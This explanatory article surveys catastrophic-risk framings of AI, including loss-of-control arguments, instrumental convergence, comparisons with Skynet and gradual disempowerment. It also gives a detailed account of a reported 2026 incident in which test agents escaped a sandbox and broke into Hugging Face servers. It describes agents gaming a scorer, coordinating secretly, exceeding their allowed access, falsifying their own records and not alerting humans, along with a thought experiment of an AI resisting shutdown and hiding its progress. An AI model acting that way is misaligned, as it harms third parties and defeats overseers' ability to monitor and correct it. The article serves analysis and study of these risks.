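# Catastrophic-risk framings of AI: loss of control, black swans and the response of policymakers

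## What are catastrophic-risk framings of AI?

Catastrophic-risk framings of artificial intelligence (AI) present it chiefly as a possible cause of mass deaths, the collapse of services that societies depend on, or the end of human control over events. Researchers, company executives, campaigners and some legislators use these framings. Others present AI as an ordinary product, a source of economic growth, a strategic asset or hype. The idea that machines might surpass their makers has circulated among computer scientists since the 1960s. It reached a mass audience in 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, and by the autumn of 2026 AI companies, their staff and governments were openly arguing about it.

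Framing an issue means presenting it so that some features, causes and remedies stand out over others. A framing can do this without making any false statements. People who agree on all the facts of an event can still disagree about what kind of event it was.

### One incident, three tellings

In July 2026 a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that the model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and had carried out the hack to get a higher score on an internal test.

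An engineer who treats the incident as a security failure will blame a leaky sandbox and a company whose defences failed. The engineer will ask for better isolation, tighter control of passwords and keys, and quicker disclosure of breaches, much as after a break-in by human hackers. A product-liability lawyer would argue that OpenAI built a system that did something OpenAI did not intend, and that another company bore the damage, so the developer should have to test more thoroughly and pay for the harm.

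Others see the break-in as an early, small case of machines escaping human control. State legislators who had sponsored safety laws for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) came close to this view in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" and wrote that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably keep models from "going rogue". People who take this view further regard a better sandbox as a stopgap and want the power to slow or halt the development of stronger models.

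The accounts differ over the cause, and therefore over what will happen next. If the sandbox was at fault, replacing it with a sound one ends the problem. If one model had a defect, retraining that model should be enough. On the takeover account, more capable models will find other ways out, and each repair only delays the next escape. Later incidents can count for or against each account, so choosing between them is partly an empirical matter.

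The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 ways of describing AI, and the concerns each one raises, in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of policy metaphors from the Institute for Law & AI. Describing AI as a product raises questions about procurement and product-safety rules, while describing it as a driver of global catastrophic or existential risk raises the question of whether to pause or halt progress. The security framing has only a loose counterpart in his table, AI as a "vulnerable attack surface", because that entry concerns attacks on AI systems, and at Hugging Face the AI system was the attacker. Maas also notes that product-safety rules may miss risks that arise while a system is still in development. This weakness of the product framing fits the case closely, because the OpenAI model was in an internal test and had not been sold to any customer when it broke in.

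The evidence that wording affects policy supports a fairly modest claim, that framing changes which remedies people consider first. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. A majority in both groups still favoured law and order, though it was smaller in the virus group. His institutional examples suggest a stronger effect. The US military's habit of treating the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, helped to expand its role in cybersecurity and to create US Cyber Command. A court that likens a chatbot to a search engine may give its developer some of the protection that US law gives online services for content their users post, while a court that sees the chatbot as a creator of content may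 hold the developer liable. Lurid framings have had mixed results. Campaigners who dwelt on gruesome injuries gained support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but the approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". Most of this evidence is case history, in which wording was one influence among several.

### Terms that need to stay apart

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential services, though laws set their own thresholds. *Existential risk* is the narrower risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover from it. An existential disaster could also happen without killing anybody, for example if people lived on in comfort but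 had no prospect of ever governing themselves again.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that people cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost. The Hugging Face break-in does not meet this definition, since OpenAI could still stop its systems. The company halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls, according to an AFP report in Gulf News. Researchers most often suspect that a loss of control would result from *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, but most misalignment is trivial. *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025) describes a game-playing agent that its developers trained to collect points in a race. The agent collected them by going round in circles and did not win the race.

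*Misuse* occurs when someone uses an AI system to cause harm and the system does what they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, told AFP that he thinks human misuse, such as an AI-enabled terror attack, is the greater risk over the next year or two, and that his existential fears concern future systems. The distinction matters for remedies because vetting customers may keep a dangerous model away from terrorists but does nothing about a model that misbehaves in its developer's own laboratory.

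Brookings quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of *superintelligence* as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The term describes a level of ability, not a particular harm, so a person can expect superintelligence soon and look forward to it. It is also possible to fear an AI-assisted plague without believing that superintelligence will ever exist.

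Popular culture tends to combine all of these. In the *Terminator* films, which James Cameron began in 1984, the United States gives control of its nuclear weapons to Skynet, a defence computer network that becomes self-aware. When its operators try to switch it off, Skynet starts a nuclear war that kills billions of people, and its machines hunt down the survivors. It also sends robots back in time to kill the mother of the future leader of the human resistance before he is born, and later to kill him as a boy.

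Some scholars prefer to call an AI disaster a "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for an unexpected event that has extreme impact and seems explicable afterwards. In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas connects the "algorithmic black swan" with preparedness and with regulation of diffuse or extreme harms that markets are unlikely to address. In contrast, comparing AI to Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films, presents it as an enemy, and the natural response is to fight it or dismiss it as fiction.

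### The warnings, from 1965 to 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in 1965. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No such machine existed by 2023. Sceptics can fairly cite this when they question later dates, though it does not bear on Good's reasoning. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) moved attention from the machine's speed to its goals, with the example of an AI that is told to make paper clips and turns the world's resources into them. In the same year Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Max Tegmark warned that the long-term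 impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

These arguments concerned machines that nobody had built. The tone changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". It included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* followed two months later. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable standing. The heads of the top US laboratories signed it. The organisers said they kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Because the statement gives no mechanism, probability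 or remedy, people who disagreed about all three could sign it, but an official who took it seriously still had to work out what to do.

On 28 July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development. They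 did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not use the word "extinction".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned of extinction for many years, complained about that restraint. The letter mentions the need to "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would think of models that sometimes escape and hack other companies, while the signatories had in mind future systems that hide their tracks, copy themselves and finally crush humanity. The phrase could refer to either the security telling or the takeover telling. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer names. The letter is in any case weak evidence of what the workforce thinks. According to a tally reproduced on thezvi, the signatories made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI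 and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, with senior people well represented.

Six weeks later, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) printed the post with replies from two colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), agreed with Coxon. He put the danger above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible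 loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In September, Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier laboratories since 2023. It spread more widely than any of the others, and *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports 150 million views. The same article says a Pentagon official dismissed the episode as a "doom loop".

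Coxon claimed less than the headlines implied. He called the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not fake, as The Next Web pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reason was that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will otherwise get there first. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. This weakens the suspicion that he was talking up the company's value, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

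His post and the replies to it are good evidence that some of the people who build these systems are afraid of them, but much weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Axios urged readers to take the warnings seriously because insiders see models that the public does not, but conceded in the same piece that such warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages of this kind are "absolutely unscientific". Hubinger's figure does rest on personal judgement, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it.

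More senior figures then issued warnings with shorter timelines. On 12 September Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other computers. In November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI development at Meta, said that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, also quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow down his own laboratory.

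By late 2026, the systems that prompted this alarm can do original technical work beyond the expertise of the people directing them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs step by step. A day later, the Lean community certified it as correct in a blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard,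 no one yet fully understands the proof. Mathematics makes AI look somewhat more capable than it is elsewhere, because a machine can check the answer, which is possible in few other human activities. In computer security, the evidence of AI's ability is the break-in at Hugging Face. Safety testing has meanwhile become harder, and Coxon told Axios that models know when they are being tested. Pachocki wrote, in a post quoted in Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. None of these systems greatly exceeds people in almost every domain, and Russell, who thinks that a future AI could kill everyone, told AFP that this fear does not extend to current systems.

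## How could AI escape human control, and how does that differ from Skynet?

The usual argument for expecting a loss of control has four premises. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have each given versions of it, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning step by step before they turn to its critics. In outline it runs:

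1. AI systems will become much more capable than people at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intended.
3. Very different goals give a capable system the same dangerous subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. This is *instrumental convergence*.
4. By the time people notice that something is wrong, they will be unable to correct the system or switch it off.

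If all of this is true, people will share the world with a system that they cannot stop and that works towards a goal they did not choose. Having a goal here means only what it means for a chess program, which picks moves by how much they improve its chances of winning, whether or not it cares about the result.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *The Problem* (2024) that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because once people automate a computational task, machines usually come to do it far better than they can. In the board game Go, AI programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can also give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth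 of the human brain. An AI that could redesign itself might then set off Good's intelligence explosion. However, the Go example is not enough to support MIRI's conclusion. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, but an AI cannot practice diplomacy or running a company that way.

Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the problem of specifying goals with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. Developers today rarely state a goal outright. They reward a system for behaviour that scores well, and the system may learn to pursue the score, as the agent in the racing game did. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. If the thesis is correct, greater intelligence would not fix the problem, because a system might understand perfectly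 well what its developers meant and still pursue something else.

A wrong goal becomes dangerous through instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system cannot finish any task if it is switched off, and it can usually do the task better with more money and computing power. Swoboda and colleagues also list improving its own abilities and protecting its final goal from alteration as instrumental goals, since a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one. This brings the system into conflict with its developers when they discover their mistake and try to correct it, and if it plans better than they do, it will have foreseen the attempt.

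### A worked example

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, recounts a thought experiment that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Somebody asks an advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job.

Suppose the system is better than any person at mathematics, programming, trading and persuasion. Its developers trained it by rewarding proofs that passed a computer check. They wanted a diligent mathematician that would stay within its budget, but they got a system that takes whatever actions make a checked proof most likely. Nobody could tell the difference during training, because the system had a fixed set of computers and no way to obtain more.

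Then the developers connect the system to the internet. More computing power would make a proof more likely, so it earns money by trading and rents machines, and later it breaks into machines that nobody will rent to it. A shutdown would make a proof much less likely, so it stores copies of itself elsewhere. Alarmed developers are more likely to shut it down, so it keeps its progress reports unremarkable. Eventually an engineer traces the stolen computing power and cuts the electricity to the original data centre, but the copies keep running. Nobody ever tells the system to hurt people, who are relevant to its goal only because they own hardware and could interrupt it.

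In the real proof of November 2026, Claude worked on the same task as the system in the thought experiment, but within a project that a mathematician steered. The danger in the thought experiment therefore comes from the system's superhuman abilities in many fields, its freedom to choose its own means, and a goal that puts no limit on those means, rather than from the task. A critic can ask why developers would ever give a system any of these three things.

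### Comparison with Skynet

In the first *Terminator* film, Skynet concludes that all humans are a threat, including those on its own side. The proof-seeking system does harm without hostility, as a side effect of getting what it needs or as a precaution against interruption. The two scenarios are most alike in the attempted shutdown that starts Skynet's war, but the expert argument includes nothing like the long hunt for survivors that follows.

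Unlike the plot of the *Terminator* films, the argument that AI could escape human control does not depend on machines becoming conscious. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet works perfectly as military equipment until it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. According to the argument, a system that picks actions by their expected effect on a goal would resist shutdown whether or not it had any experiences. It would therefore be a mistake to wait for signs of an inner life before worrying, and a proof that machines can never be conscious would not weaken the argument.

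Skynet goes online on 4 August and starts the war 25 days later. Some advocates expect a loss of control about as sudden, because an intelligence explosion would leave people little time to react. Their argument would also hold for a slower change if people were even slower to correct it.

The means differ more, because Skynet starts out with a nuclear arsenal, whereas the system in the argument has to acquire its weapons. Russell gave two examples in the AFP report in Gulf News: an AI might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or it might persuade people to start a nuclear war, partly by hacking into early-warning systems. The second ends much as the film does, except that people launch the weapons, and neither involves humanoid robots with guns.

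Skynet's operators notice that something has changed and panic. The operators of a real system might see nothing alarming until late, because a system with a reason to avoid shutdown would also have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. But weaker systems may give warning by misbehaving clumsily long before a strong one can hide what it is doing, and the break-in at Hugging Face could be such a warning.

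The films and the argument mainly share the idea that an AI would resist being shut down. In the films, Skynet resists because it is self-aware and afraid, whereas the argument requires only that an AI has a task left to finish. Some details in the sequels also fit the argument surprisingly well. In the third film, the heroes look for Skynet's central computer and find that there isn't one, because the program has spread across thousands of servers. In the 2019 film, they have prevented Skynet, but a different AI built for cyberwarfare turns on humanity. This matches the experts' view that the danger comes from how such machines are built, so eliminating any one of them would not remove it.

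The Terminator films are most misleading about the war between people and machines. Human guerrillas hold out for decades and finally beat Skynet, which turns to time travel as a last resort. If AI surpassed people in planning, science and persuasion, there would be no such war to win. Experts who take the loss-of-control argument seriously want to act before such a machine exists, while a story about brave resistance implies that people could act afterwards.

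### Objections to the premises

Many researchers doubt that such a machine is coming, at least for a long time. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He does not expect language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, to lead to human-level intelligence. In a 2023 essay for Noema magazine, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that even the possibility of superintelligence was "far from a consensus view" among AI researchers. They also doubted that performance on a set of tasks can capture human intelligence.

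LeCun doubts one route to superintelligence, but somebody may find another. Swoboda and colleagues point out that experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong about the risk. That is a reason to be equally cautious about confident reassurance and confident alarm. Events have weakened some of the older grounds for doubt. Richards and colleagues mentioned that the models of 2023 sometimes failed at critical logical inferences, a complaint that is harder to make after the Riemann proof. Yet the political scientist Ian Bremmer could still write for GZERO Media in September 2026 that no AI system is better than most humans at most tasks. Calling superintelligence remote is harder to defend than it was in 2023, and calling it impossible would require some barrier at or near the human level, which nobody has identified.

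Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence might arrive, but questions what goals it would have. Swoboda and colleagues quote her telling El País in 2024 that she did not believe such a system "wouldn't care about our values". The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, but it says only that a highly intelligent system with bad goals is possible. It gives no reason to think that training will produce one. Systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing might pick up human values along with knowledge. Experiments are needed to show whether they do, and whether those values would survive further training and much greater power. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence suggests that the developers do not regard the question as settled.

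A more basic objection is that AI systems are tools and have no goals. A chatbot produces text when someone asks a question, and then it stops. It has nothing to achieve between questions, so it has no reason to protect itself or gather resources, and instrumental convergence does not apply. This was a fair description of most AI products in 2023.

The tool objection applies less well to AI agents. MIRI considers it very likely that a superintelligence would show goal-oriented behaviour, and commercial demand is a reason to agree, since customers want agents that finish a job and find a way round obstacles. Under the loss-of-control argument, that same behaviour is dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard or a person. The objection still has some force, because an agent with a short, bounded task has little to gain from long-term schemes, and developers can choose to build such agents.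 It is therefore more useful as design advice than as a prediction of what companies will do.

### Physical limits and checkpoints

Richards and colleagues give most weight to AI's physical dependence on people, who mine and ship the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and lay the cables. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, which would be as necessary to it as oxygen-producing plants are to people. It could dispense with people only if the whole economy ran without them, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software. Every major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to see the danger and intervene.

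The essay similarly argues that an AI with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction could kill very large numbers of people, but that governments would first have to build such systems, and people could and should stop them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an imaginary "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he too was calling AI an existential risk, although he was referring to malicious use.

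Swoboda and colleagues answer by separating the time before a superintelligence exists from the time after. They think the checkpoints are of little use once it exists. The system could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, exploit unknown flaws in the software of power grids and military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so embedded in essential services that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. Before it exists, people can still choose not to build it. To do so, they would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, even though new models have surprised their makers, and everyone able to build it would have to agree not to. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

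Part of this reply is true by definition, since a system that outdoes people at virtually everything will also outdo them at avoiding shutdown. But intelligence alone does not supply electricity, and several of the methods on the list work through people, such as the traders who deal with the system and the staff who believe its messages. The dependence that Richards and colleagues describe is therefore real, but it protects people from extinction better than it protects them from losing control, because a system that needs the workers at a power station has a reason to keep them alive and working but no reason to obey them.

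The checkpoints before that stage depend on institutions, and the evidence that institutions will use them is mixed. OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026 shows that a company can stop when something has gone wrong, but it stopped only after the break-in, and its competitors were free to continue. Richards and colleagues assume that people will recognize a checkpoint when they reach one and will use it. If they are right, the argument fails at its last step because people heeded the sort of warning that Richards and colleagues consider overdone.

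### Is the danger too vague?

Writing in GZERO Media, Bremmer mainly complains that the account of how AI would destroy the world is "vague". Challenged to be specific, Jacob Coxon mentioned a new virus and a "hacking spree" against critical infrastructure. Bremmer takes both seriously but classes them as crisis risks, which could cause panic and loss of life without ending civilisation. He expects people to use AI for bad purposes and some models to go rogue and cause unexpected mischief, but not "Skynet launching the nukes".

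In the AFP report in Gulf News, Russell says people should not expect to know in detail how a superintelligent AI could wipe them out, just as chimpanzees probably could not give all the right answers if asked how humans could do the same to them. He says such an AI might act in ways beyond human understanding, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere.

The comparison with chimpanzees explains why an honest advocate might have few details. A weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. But that confidence rests on a long record of such games, and there is no record of people against superintelligence. The comparison can only persuade someone who already accepts that AI will be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. It also makes the claim very hard to test, because any gap in the story can be blamed on people not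 being clever enough to fill it.

Bremmer's distinction also has a gap. A virus or a hacking spree is a crisis if somebody can stop the system responsible, but the argument is about a system that nobody can stop. Researchers can examine whether a given model can evade its operators even if they don't know what it would do next. An advocate who says "this model can copy itself to other machines and resist removal" has made a fairly precise claim, even without saying what would happen afterwards.

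### Losing control by degrees

Some researchers think that people could lose control without a single AI system breaking away. Kasirzadeh calls the familiar scenarios *decisive* because one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. She contrasts them with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from AI weaken society over the years until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

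She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers get into homes through mirrors and refrigerators, and democratic governments watch their citizens much as authoritarian ones do. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, old disinformation hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while each government is busy with its own emergency.

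This story does not require a superintelligence, and several of its elements already exist in milder forms. Its weak point is the claim that society could not recover. Kasirzadeh herself raises the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one region quickly spreads everywhere, as happened with COVID-19. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be global. But the world recovered from the pandemic's disruption, so the example is little evidence that a collapse could be permanent. The story also involves a loss of control only in a loose sense, because people lose the ability to govern events without any AI system gaining it.

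*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a quieter process that doesn't require a crash. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do all of this work better and more cheaply, firms and states will no longer need people and will lose much of the pressure to look after them. The closest existing case is the *rentier state*, which lives on revenue such as oil income and so has less reason to attend to its citizens.

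Humans could gradually lose control to AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers risks falling behind its rivals. At first, people might live comfortably on investments or a state income while machines made more and more of the decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot meet their basic needs, even though the economy looks rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. It places much of the remedy in how societies adopt AI and whether they provide for people's needs.

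Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed they were losing control, the obvious remedies would move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

In this version of the argument, people in general could lose their influence even if training went well and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. The argument does assume AI that can replace people in nearly all kinds of work, so doubts about how soon that will happen apply here too. It is less open to the charge of vagueness, because economists can measure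 whether labour's share of income falls.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that the people in both accounts are remarkably passive. In his view, the accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that the process would be uniform, because the European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps a tighter grip on the economy.

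He proposes the term *social singularity* for the point at which the expectation of superintelligence alone provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before superintelligence exists, and might prevent it from being built. The open letters and resignations of 2026 are reactions of this kind, though they have not yet redirected AI development much.

Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would slide quietly into irrelevance, but weaker reasons to think they would succeed in resisting. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The British government used soldiers against the Luddites, and those soldiers could have refused. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state whose police and army are largely automated, which would leave few people able to refuse. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the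 gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades.

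## What have AI agents already done outside their instructions?

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It bears on two premises of the loss-of-control argument: that training gives systems goals nobody intended, and that people notice too late. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides part of the evidence. The three outside investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI, where they reviewed records of about 1,300 agents at work. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

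### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone, without internet access. It had turned off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

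Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that for 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness can't be used to break in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack came from those 198. Agents with an impossible task rarely gave up, and instead looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages for others in an internal service for installing software, and asked for ideas. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files there.

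Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they did not just submit it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag, and nothing they did afterwards improved their scores.

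Instead the agents spent days on joint projects to fool the scorer. A few acted as coordinators, and one of these handed out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined in, including more than 90% of those that had already been using the message board for some hours.

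Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. These figures are uncertain because they rest on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and because the classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators had no time to check its work closely, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

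The damage was modest for a break-in of this size. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken over a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a staging post. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

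Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent three days later. It said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover this a day later. By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

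OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice, which is the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first note from one agent to others dates from 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

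### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

The records show that the agents often wrote that Hugging Face lay outside the scope of their task. One agent acknowledged this and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well be right.

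Some agents held back, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others set odd limits. An agent with access to a hacked email account asked whether it could write to a researcher to request data, and another agent vetoed this as social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security. Both respected the veto while the hacking continued. No agent alerted a human, and in roughly 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

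At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain faked entries. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler ones that they missed. In their written reasoning, the agents nearly always aimed to fool the automated scorer and hardly ever mentioned deceiving people. That is only partly reassuring, because human investigators depend on the same records.

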